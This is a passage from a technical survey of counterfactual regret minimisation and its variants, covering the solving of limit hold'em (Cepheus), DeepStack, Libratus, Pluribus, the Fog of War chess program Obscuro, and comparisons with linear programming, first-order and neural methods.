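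In each of the four families of abstraction tested, exploitability fell as the number of buckets grew, although earlier work on a toy game had found exceptions. But the gains diminished, and even the best program was far from equilibrium.

### Solving limit hold'em itself

Hands that differ only in their suits are strategically identical, so merging them loses no accuracy. This reduces limit hold'em to 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, more than 300 times as many as in the largest game solved before. Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on this full game to produce the program Cepheus.

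The regrets and the average strategy needed 262 TB at four bytes per number. The cluster had 200 machines, each with a 1 TB disk and 32 GB of memory, so the tables would not have fit even on the disks. As a first step in shrinking them, the program multiplied each floating-point value it computed by a scaling factor and truncated it to an integer before storing it.

Tammelin and colleagues then used the structure of poker to compress these integers. They sorted the public cards by how many suits could still make a flush and then by rank, and sorted the private hands by their chance of winning. This often makes neighbouring entries in the table similar, so the program can predict each value from earlier ones and store only the error, which is usually small and compresses well. If three neighbouring regrets are 5,120, 5,123 and 5,121, and each prediction is the previous value, the program stores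 5,120, 3 and −2. The compression shrank the regrets by a factor of about 13 and the average strategy by about 28.

The scaling factor must be chosen carefully. On Rhode Island hold'em, Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven values between 0.25 and 64. All the runs progressed equally for the first hundred iterations, but four never reached 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations because their regrets were too coarse. Runs with large factors converged reliably but took more space. Runs with very small factors could also take more space, since the extra iterations they needed let the regrets grow larger.

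CFR+ suits compressed storage on disk because it updates every value in every iteration. The program can read a block, update all of it and write it back. A sampling method updates scattered entries, so it would have to unpack a whole block to change a few of them.

To divide the work, the program cut the game after the second betting round. There are 63 betting sequences that reach this point and 1,755 distinct sets of three public cards, which gives 110,565 subgames. One machine handled the part of the tree before the cut, and 199 others shared the subgames. In each iteration a subgame received at most 2,352 probabilities, one for each private hand of each player, and returned the same number of counterfactual values. At eight bytes per number, this is about 2 GB in each direction (Tammelin and colleagues give half that), far less than the regrets on disk. Reading and writing the disks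 added only about 5% to the running time.

Each iteration took 61 minutes on average. The run took 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days and used 900 core-years of computation and 10.9 TB of disk space.

### How close Cepheus is to perfect

Bowling and colleagues used the accelerated best response to measure the computed strategy's exploitability, which was 0.986 mbb/g. They had tested the best-response program on small games and against independent calculations for simple hold'em strategies.

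The two best responses also bound the value of the game. Cepheus's strategy as the dealer earns at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent, and its strategy in the other seat holds any dealer to at most 89.7 mbb/g. The game's value to the dealer lies between these bounds, which proves that the dealer has an advantage. The difference between the bounds, 2.0 mbb/g, is the gap, which is twice the exploitability up to rounding.

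Cepheus's exploitability meets the target of 1 mbb/g, which comes from the lifetime of play described earlier. A perfect opponent would still have about a 6% chance of being behind after that lifetime, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that they have a strategy for the game from its start, not for every position that bad play might produce.

The published strategy is the current strategy of CFR+. Bowling and colleagues also computed the average strategy, but found it more exploitable and discarded it. The average took up roughly 6 TB, which is not included in the 10.9 TB. The convergence proof for CFR+ covers only the average, so nobody could have guaranteed in advance that the current strategy would be good enough. The result doesn't depend on that proof, because the best response measures the error of the finished strategy directly.

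Cepheus's play settles some old arguments among players. As dealer, it almost never opens by just calling instead of raising (0.06% of the time). It also almost never makes the last permitted raise of the first round, even with a pair of aces, although some strong players do so with many hands. When it is not the dealer, it folds fewer hands than most people do. Other equilibrium strategies might differ. The University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group has published the CFR+ code under an open-source licence.

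### Bets of any size

In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack. The version used in research gives each player 200 big blinds per hand and has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so even one full traversal is impossible. Every strong program has combined CFR with other methods. The table lists the variants used in three poker programs and in Obscuro, a program for a form of chess with hidden pieces, and what each variant did.

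| Program | Before play | During play | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | CFR+, to create training data for neural networks | RM+ with simultaneous updates and equal weights | won 492 mbb/g over 44,852 hands |
| Libratus | Monte Carlo CFR on an abstraction | CFR+ in vector form | won 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus (six players) | Monte Carlo CFR with linear weights | linear CFR or Monte Carlo CFR, depending on the size of the subgame | won 48 mbb/g over 10,000 hands |
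| Obscuro | none | predictive CFR+, current strategy | won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player |

Abstraction alone does much worse in no-limit poker than in limit poker, because it must also restrict the bet sizes. If an opponent bets an amount that the simplified game lacks, the program rounds it to one that the game includes. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested programs of this kind against local best response, an opponent that uses the program's action probabilities to work out which hands it may hold, then picks the best action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. Its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win. Local best response won between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb/g from three leading programs, more than four times what it would win from someone who folded every hand.

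One experiment isolated the effect of the bet sizes. The researchers solved a version with 100 big blinds per player that merged no hands but allowed only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all in. Solving it took about 14 CPU-years. Local best response lost to the resulting strategy when limited to the same bets, but won 2,403 mbb/g when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the third and fourth rounds.

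### DeepStack

DeepStack solves a new, smaller game at every decision instead of precomputing a strategy. It stores only how likely it is to hold each hand and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. The new strategy must not let the opponent expect to win more than that with any hand, so the method does not require an estimate of how the opponent has been playing.

In the first two betting rounds, the small game stops at the end of the current round. From there, a neural network estimates the counterfactual values of all hands for both players. These values depend on the current strategies, so the program must run the network again in every CFR iteration. The cutoff and a short list of bets reduce the small game to about 10⁷ decision points, and one graphics card solves it in under five seconds.

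During play, DeepStack uses a hybrid of CFR and CFR+. It stores regrets as RM+ does, but updates both players simultaneously and gives equal weight to all the strategies it averages, as in the original CFR. It leaves the early strategies out of the average, for example those from the first 500 of 1,000 iterations in the second and third rounds. Before the match, 1,000 iterations of CFR+ on each randomly generated situation produced the training targets for the two main networks. Solving the ten million situations for the third-round network took more than 175 core-years.

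Moravčík and colleagues proved that, if the program considers all possible bets, its exploitability is less than

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*

where ε is the error of the network, *T* is the number of CFR iterations per decision, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. More iterations reduce only the second term, so a better solver cannot make up for a poor network. The short list of bets voids the guarantee in practice.

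Limiting the program to a short list of bet sizes seems to have a modest effect if the bets are chosen well. For 100 random last-round situations, the researchers compared counterfactual values with a reference computed from nine bet sizes and 4,000 iterations. Stopping after 1,000 iterations with the same nine sizes gave a total error of 18 mbb/g. Allowing only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet gave an error of 26 mbb/g and made the game tree one-ninth the size. Replacing the pot-sized bet with a bet of twice the pot raised the error to 65 mbb/g. With the best short list, most of the error came from stopping CFR early.

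DeepStack played 33 professionals in late 2016 and won 492 ± 220 mbb/g (95% confidence interval). A method that removes much of the luck from the results gave 486 ± 40. Only 11 players finished their 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Local best response lost at least 350 mbb/g to DeepStack, which shows that DeepStack lacks the glaring weaknesses of the older programs. It does not show how much a perfect opponent could win, because local best response gives only a lower bound on that amount, and a bound below zero is uninformative.

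### Libratus and Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus, which starts from a strategy for the whole game that they call the blueprint. They computed it with Monte Carlo CFR on an abstraction that merged no hands in the first two betting rounds and grouped the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last round into 1.25 million buckets. The program used external sampling, but in about the last half of the run it usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the computation three times faster. This skipping requires regrets that can fall far below zero, so it would not work with RM+, which resets negative regrets to zero.

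From the third round on, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and solved the rest of the hand with CFR+, treating every combination of cards separately. Brown and Sandholm chose CFR+ for this part because it does better on small games that need a precise solution.

Solving one part of a poker game in isolation is risky, because the opponent can change which hands they reach it with. Libratus instead solves a modified subgame in which the opponent may accept a fixed payoff for their hand rather than play on. The payoff is the blueprint's estimate of what that hand should earn, so CFR+ has to find a strategy against which no hand earns much more than its estimate. Libratus leaves out this safeguard when it first reaches the third round, where the riskier method often works well in practice. If the opponent makes a bet that the abstraction lacks, the program solves a new subgame that includes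 the bet. In a small poker game, this reduced exploitability to 119 mbb/g, from 1,465 mbb/g with rounding the bet.

Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, show how much each part contributed:

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with unlikely actions removed in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Subgame solving, with only the bets that Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
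| Subgame solving as used against people | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was no better than the older program, so Libratus's lead came from computation during play. This doesn't show that CFR+ was decisive, because subgame solving also removed the card buckets and the rounding of bets, and no version used another solver in the subgames. Discounted CFR later usually did better than CFR+ on subgames from Libratus.

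In January 2017 Libratus beat four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em by 147 mbb/g over 20 days. During the match it extended its blueprint overnight, typically to cover three bet sizes that its opponents had been using. DeepStack won by a larger margin, but Brown and Sandholm point out that its opponents were not specialists in this form of the game, and that nobody had shown it beating the best earlier programs.

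Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in *Science* in 2019, plays six-player poker. It computed its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR, and during the early part of the run it gave later iterations more weight, as in linear CFR. During play it searched only a few moves ahead, using a vector form of linear CFR for smaller subgames and Monte Carlo CFR for larger ones. Playing against five professionals at a time, it won 48 mbb/g over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. CFR is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium with more than two players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is only experimental.

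### Fog of War chess

Players of Fog of War chess see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked player 16–4 in 2024. It also won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. It ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

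Poker methods do not carry over directly to Fog of War chess. In two-player hold'em, both players know the public cards and the betting, which leaves at most about 1.6 million possible combinations of private hands. In Fog of War chess, the number of positions consistent with what both players know can reach 10¹⁸. Obscuro lists the positions that are possible given what it has seen, usually fewer than a million, and samples a few hundred to build a game tree. It leaves out positions that, as far as it can tell, the opponent knows Obscuro can rule out. This keeps the tree small but has no general guarantee.

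One of Obscuro's processor threads runs predictive CFR+ on the tree while two others extend it. Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, estimates the value of each new position as if both players could see the whole board. At a new information set, CFR normally starts by playing every move equally often. If one of ten moves keeps the game level, at 0, and the other nine lose, at −1, adding those moves to the tree would drop the position's estimated value from 0 to −0.9. To avoid this, Obscuro starts with Stockfish's preferred move, which the theory allows because CFR's first strategy can be anything.

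Obscuro plays the current strategy of predictive CFR+ and never computes an average. Zhang and Sandholm give two reasons. Small variations in processor speed make the stopping point slightly random, which already mixes the last few strategies. They also found that the current strategies typically had a gap of about half a pawn in the tree that the program had built. That is small compared with the value of a whole game, but a chess player would notice it. The measurement also leaves out errors in Stockfish's estimates and in the choice of positions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees that this solver's current strategy converges.

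Zhang and Sandholm changed one component at a time and played the full program against each weakened version:

| Change to Obscuro | Score of the full program |
|---|---|
| Simple evaluation, counting pieces and visible squares, instead of Stockfish | 81.9% |
| No limit on how many moves it randomises between | 70.2% |
| Part of the old strategy held fixed when it solves a new tree | 58.0% |
| Tree growth guided by exploration from both players instead of one | 53.3% |
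| All the opponent's possible situations weighted equally at the start of the tree | 53.3% |

The evaluation function mattered most, followed by the limit on randomising, which changes only how the program uses CFR's output. Obscuro never randomises among more than three moves, and it ignores alternatives whose probability did not stay positive throughout the second half of the search. This removes moves that the solver happens to be trying when time runs out, which matters more when a program plays the current strategy than when it plays the average strategy.

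The full Obscuro scored 85.1% against the best earlier program, which used linear programming to solve its trees. A version with growing-tree CFR but without the last four improvements in the table scored 72.6%. The 72.6% reflects both the change of solver and a new way of growing the tree. None of the tests replaced predictive CFR+ with CFR+ or discounted CFR, so it is unknown how much prediction contributes to Obscuro's strength.

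## CFR+ against linear programming, first-order methods and neural networks

Linear programming is the oldest alternative to CFR, and the strongest Fog of War chess program before Obscuro used it to solve its game trees. The other two kinds of alternative are first-order methods from optimisation, which have better proven convergence rates, and neural networks, which can handle games too large for any table.

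### Linear programming on the sequence form

The sequence form avoids the normal form's list of complete plans by giving one number to each sequence of a player's own moves, the probability that the player makes all of them. In Kuhn poker, player 1's queen has four sequences, which must satisfy two equations:

*x*(pass) + *x*(bet) = 1

*x*(pass, fold) + *x*(pass, call) = *x*(pass)

If *x* and *y* are the two players' lists of numbers, player 1's average payoff is *x*ᵀ*Ay*. Each entry of the matrix *A* is a payoff multiplied by chance's share of the reach probability. For example, if player 1 bets with the queen and player 2 calls with the jack, the entry is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. Each Kuhn player has 12 sequences, so *A* has 144 cells, only 30 of them nonzero, one for each way a hand can be dealt and played. The normal-form matrix has 27 × 64 = 1,728 cells.

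Player 1 wants the *x* that does best against the worst possible reply. The linear program has a variable *z*(*J*) for each of player 2's information sets *J*, representing the value to which player 2 can hold player 1 from there on. For each action at *J*, *z*(*J*) can be at most what player 1 earns if player 2 takes that action, including the *z* values of any information sets that follow it. Player 1 chooses *x* and *z* to maximise the sum of *z* over player 2's first information sets.

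In the Kuhn equilibrium where player 1 always opens with a pass, the three *z* values after a bet are 0. After a pass, they are 1/3 if player 2 holds the jack, 0 for the queen and −7/18 for the king. The six values add up to −1/18, the value of the game.

The simplex method moves between corners of the region that the constraints allow and stops at a solution that is exact apart from rounding. Barrier methods move through the interior of that region in fewer steps, but each step takes more computation. CFR produces an approximate solution that gets closer to an exact one with more iterations.

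Standard solvers fail on large games because storing every payoff takes too much memory, according to *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021). One last-round subgame of no-limit hold'em from the Libratus match has 95,220 sequences but 58.7 million non-zero payoffs.

*Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shrinks the matrix by writing it as the product of two much sparser matrices, plus a sparse remainder. Suppose *n* ranked hands meet at a showdown. The cells where player 1 wins form a triangle. Every cell in the largest square inside it holds the same number, so the square can be stored as a column times a row, each with *n*/2 numbers. Two triangles of half the size remain. Repeating the step until none are left takes about *n* log₂ *n* numbers in total, which for 1,024 hands is about 10,000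 instead of half a million. The factoring saves a general-purpose solver roughly the work that the showdown shortcut saves CFR, without using any knowledge of poker.

Their first test compared commercial solvers with the best of four CFR variants (CFR+ with linear averaging, CFR+ with quadratic averaging, DCFR and linear CFR). Everything ran on a single core. The table gives times in seconds.

| Game | Sequences | Non-zero payoffs | Fastest linear-programming solver | Fastest CFR variant |
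|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 12,014 | 95,056 | 0.24 | 1,823 |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 42,478 | 11,136 | 0.39 | 51,857 |
| Battleship, largest version | 3.2 million | 1.2 million | 17 | 86,284 |
| No-limit hold'em subgame A | 129,222 | 53.6 million | 295 | 11,893 |
| No-limit hold'em subgame B | 61,062 | 25.2 million | 54 | 3,350 |

CFR times above 7,200 seconds are extrapolated. CFR's target exploitability was 0.00005 of the largest payoff in the first three games and much looser in the hold'em subgames.

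These figures overstate how well linear programming compares with CFR, for two reasons. The CFR program was general-purpose and lacked the vector form's showdown shortcut, which makes a large difference in hold'em. The test also left out predictive CFR+, which is much faster on Battleship.

The second test used a fast poker-specific DCFR program on eight last-round subgames. Factoring made the matrices 52 to 80 times smaller, and the simplex method then left a gap of around 10⁻⁷ big blinds. In the same time as factoring and solving combined, DCFR reached an exploitability of 0.1 to 0.4 mbb/g. This is below the 1 mbb/g threshold for limit hold'em, so the extra precision of the simplex method would rarely matter in play. Zhang and Sandholm also estimate that their DCFR program, built for the third betting round, ran about 20 times slower on the last round than it could have. On one small third-round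 subgame, DCFR reached a lower gap than the barrier method with less than a tenth of the memory.

Linear programming is worth considering for games with up to a few million sequences and a sparse or factorable payoff matrix, especially when an exact solution is needed. It is less suitable when time is short, because linear programming solvers start slowly and overtake CFR only later.

Newer solvers may raise the limit on size. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a general-purpose solver whose GPU versions show promising results. PDLP repeats a simple step, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, and restarts occasionally. Each step multiplies vectors by the constraint matrix, much as Kim and Sandholm's matrix version of CFR does, so PDLP still needs the payoffs in memory, in full or factored form. Zhang and Sandholm's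 test did not include PDLP, and how it would compare with current CFR variants on large games remains unknown.

### First-order methods and the single step size

First-order methods solve the same problem by repeatedly shifting each player's sequence probabilities towards higher payoffs, with a penalty that keeps each new strategy near the old one. The excessive gap technique smooths both players' best-response problems and gradually reduces the smoothing. Mirror prox takes a trial step, then computes the actual step from the payoffs at the trial point. Optimistic mirror descent predicts that the next payoffs will equal the last ones. For all three, the proven bound on the gap shrinks like 1/*T* over *T* iterations, compared with 1/√*T* for CFR+.

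The proofs require a step size that is small relative to the payoff matrix, and the same step size applies across the entire tree. Suppose a player has two information sets, each with an action that is better than the alternative by one chip. Chance and the opponent lead to the first set one time in ten and to the second one time in a thousand, so the counterfactual values differ by 0.1 and 0.001. With a step size of 1, a simple gradient method takes 10 rounds to move from an even mix to the better action at the first set, and 1,000 rounds at the second. A step size of 100 cuts the second to 10 rounds, but then small changes in value can make the strategy at the first set jump from one action to the other. RM+ switches to the better action after one round at both sets, because the scale of the values cancels.

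In *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* (2019), Farina, Kroer and Sandholm split the penalty into a separate term for each information set. Their theorem requires each term's weight to be at least twice the combined weight of the sets that can follow any one action. If every action leads to ten possible sets and the player decides four times in a row, the weight at the first decision is over 8,000 times the weight at the last, and the strategy there changes correspondingly slowly. The weights depend on the shape of the game tree, not on how often play reaches each set.

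Their experiments used a 2 × 2 matrix game, Kuhn poker and a version of Leduc hold'em with five ranks, which has 390 decision points per player. The step sizes were 0.1, 2 and 200 respectively. On the first two games, the current strategies of the optimistic methods were up to twelve orders of magnitude closer to equilibrium than the output of CFR and CFR+, but CFR+ performed best on Leduc hold'em.

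On the same game, however, the better optimistic method had lower total regret than CFR+. Farina and colleagues could not explain why CFR+ still had the smaller gap. It is probably partly because alternating updates can push the gap below the average regret.

In 2024, Chakrabarti and colleagues finely tuned the step size of an optimistic method with a 1/*T* guarantee and compared it with predictive CFR+ on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, liar's dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. Predictive CFR+ produced better average strategies, but neither method consistently produced better current strategies. Tuning a separate step size for each information set would address differences in scale between information sets, but this is impractical in games as large as their version of Goofspiel, which has 5.3 million actions.

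In 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented a version of optimistic gradient descent whose step size is about one divided by the square root of the accumulated squared prediction errors. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 makes this step size 100 times smaller, so the strategies don't change. They ran the method inside CFR, separately at every information set. On six small benchmark games it performed about as well as predictive CFR+, and no algorithm was best on all six.

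This suggests that the CFR family is strong mostly because it runs a scale-free method at each information set, and that regret matching is only one such method. Regret matching also takes little computation per iteration, since it needs no projection back onto the valid probabilities. The evidence is limited to small games, and Zhang and colleagues say that earlier first-order methods fall behind as games grow.

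### Neural networks and the size at which tables stop

Limit hold'em, with its 10¹³ information sets, is about the largest game solved with tables, and no-limit hold'em is far too large for them. Neural methods replace the table with a network that estimates values for situations that were not in its training data.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) introduces Deep CFR, which keeps the outline of CFR. In each iteration the program samples thousands of partial walks through the game and stores the regrets it finds. It then trains a new network to predict the average regret of each action, and uses regret matching to turn the predictions into the next strategy. After the last iteration, it trains a second network to predict the average strategy. Deep CFR weights iterations as linear CFR does, because most other fast variants cope badly with approximation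 errors. With more iterations, the proven bound on average regret falls only to a level set by the network's error.

The main test was flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and has over a billion information sets. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 18.5 mbb/g with a network of fewer than 100,000 parameters. Neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that trains networks to approximate best responses and their average, reached 23.5. These figures are half of those Brown and colleagues report, because their figures add up both players' exploitability. A table that grouped the game's decisions into 3.6 million buckets did about as well as Deep CFR.

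Full tables for this game would still fit in memory, since two tables for a billion information sets with three actions each take about 24 GB. The tabular method eventually reaches a lower error than Deep CFR, but Deep CFR needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples to converge.

Brown and colleagues evaluated Deep CFR in full limit hold'em only by match results. It lost by 11 mbb/g to a strategy with 330 million buckets and beat neural fictitious self-play by 43 mbb/g. Match results are a poor guide to how far a strategy is from equilibrium, as they were for the 2010 competition programs.

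*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) made exact measurement possible on larger games by providing fast best-response programs for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. One is liar's dice, and the other four are versions of 3 × 3 tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn.

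One study tested whether neural methods derived from game theory beat ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which trains a network to favour actions that led to high rewards. It compared seven algorithms over 7,000 runs with many different settings, training for ten million steps in each run. ESCHER, the only method derived from CFR, was not competitive on any game. Neural fictitious self-play sometimes came close to the policy-gradient methods but usually did worse. The policy-gradient methods, including the widely used PPO, performed best and had roughly equal results.

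PPO had earlier done very badly in such games. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022), it had an estimated exploitability of 1.00 on abrupt dark Hex after ten million steps, where 1 means losing every game. The difference is largely due to the entropy coefficient, which sets how much the network is rewarded for randomising. Rudolph and colleagues found that values between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best, while the defaults in popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

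The same study ran tabular methods for 512 iterations on the hidden-move games. The last row gives approximate results for magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method with an extra penalty for large policy changes. These results were measured using a learned opponent, so they may be too low.

| Method | Abrupt dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.193 | 0.102 | 0.287 |
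| CFR | 0.0296 | 0.0108 | 0.0162 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| DCFR | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Predictive CFR+ | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 |
| Magnetic mirror descent (neural) | about 0.20 | about 0.14 | – |

The paper defines exploitability as half the gap, but the formula for its software omits the factor of one half, so the tabular figures may be double the true values. Even so, CFR+ was around 100 times closer to equilibrium than the neural method. A tabular run is also not especially slow. If an iteration takes about as long as a best response, 512 iterations take four to seven hours on a 24-core machine.

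Among the tabular methods, CFR+ had between a seventh and a thirtieth of the error of plain CFR. DCFR did best in two of the three games. None of the three is poker, so this result weakens the rule that predictive methods do best outside poker.

For games of this size, a table is clearly better. When a game is too large for a table, the case for basing a neural method on CFR is much weaker, although Rudolph and colleagues tested only one such method, which was not Deep CFR, and ran it for only ten million steps.

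### What public software includes

Public libraries tend to offer several CFR variants. *GPU-CFR* supports CFR, CFR+, DCFR and predictive CFR+, with simultaneous or alternating updates. Rudolph and colleagues released software with CFR+, DCFR and predictive solvers, and used DCFR to compute the near-equilibrium opponents for their matches. Another library, LiteEFG, compiles a game into a graph and runs it in fast single-threaded code. Nguyen and colleagues describe predictive CFR+ with alternating updates as the best performer on most benchmark games.

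According to Brown and colleagues, every competitive entrant in the Annual Computer Poker Competition used some form of tabular CFR for at least six years before 2019. Neural networks have not displaced it in poker. *GPU-CFR* notes that systems combining learned models with search during play still run tabular CFR on the rest of the game tree.

This evidence shows that CFR+ is a standard component and baseline among researchers, but not how often others, such as poker players who study with commercial solvers, use it or a later variant.

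### Two players, zero sum, perfect recall

The guarantee behind CFR+ holds only in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. Schmid's example of two drivers shows why the payoffs must add up to zero. Suppose a driver earns 1 for going while the other stops and 0 for stopping, and each loses 10 in a crash. If they take turns going, each earns an average of 0.5 per round. Always stopping would have earned 0 and always going would have lost 4.5 per round, so both drivers have negative regret.

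Their average strategies nevertheless do badly. Each driver goes half the time, so if they choose independently, they crash in a quarter of the rounds and each loses 2.25 on average. Either could gain 2.25 by always stopping. The drivers' payoffs from actual play do not cancel as they would in a zero-sum game.

The guarantee fails with more than two players, even if their payoffs add up to zero. Adding a bystander who makes no decisions and receives the opposite of the drivers' combined payoff makes the game zero-sum with three players, but the drivers' averages are as bad as before. Low regret still limits what each player could gain against the record of their joint play, but it does not guarantee that their separate averages form an equilibrium.

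CFR also loses some of its practical lead in multiplayer games. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, fictitious play had lower exploitability than CFR on card games with five and six cards, fluctuated less and ran faster. The lowest exploitability, well below 10⁻⁴, came from running 1,000 iterations of fictitious play and then a method that directly reduces exploitability. CFR can still be useful in multiplayer games, as Pluribus showed, even though it isn't guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium there.

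Linear programming and the first-order methods above need perfect recall, as CFR does. In the sequence form, the probabilities at each information set must add up to the probability of the one sequence of the player's own moves that leads there. If two different sequences can lead to the same set, no such equation exists, so these methods fail along with CFR's decomposition. Designers of poker abstractions sometimes give up perfect recall, discarding information about earlier cards so that the program can distinguish more hands in the current round. The standard proofs then no longer apply, even within the simplified game.
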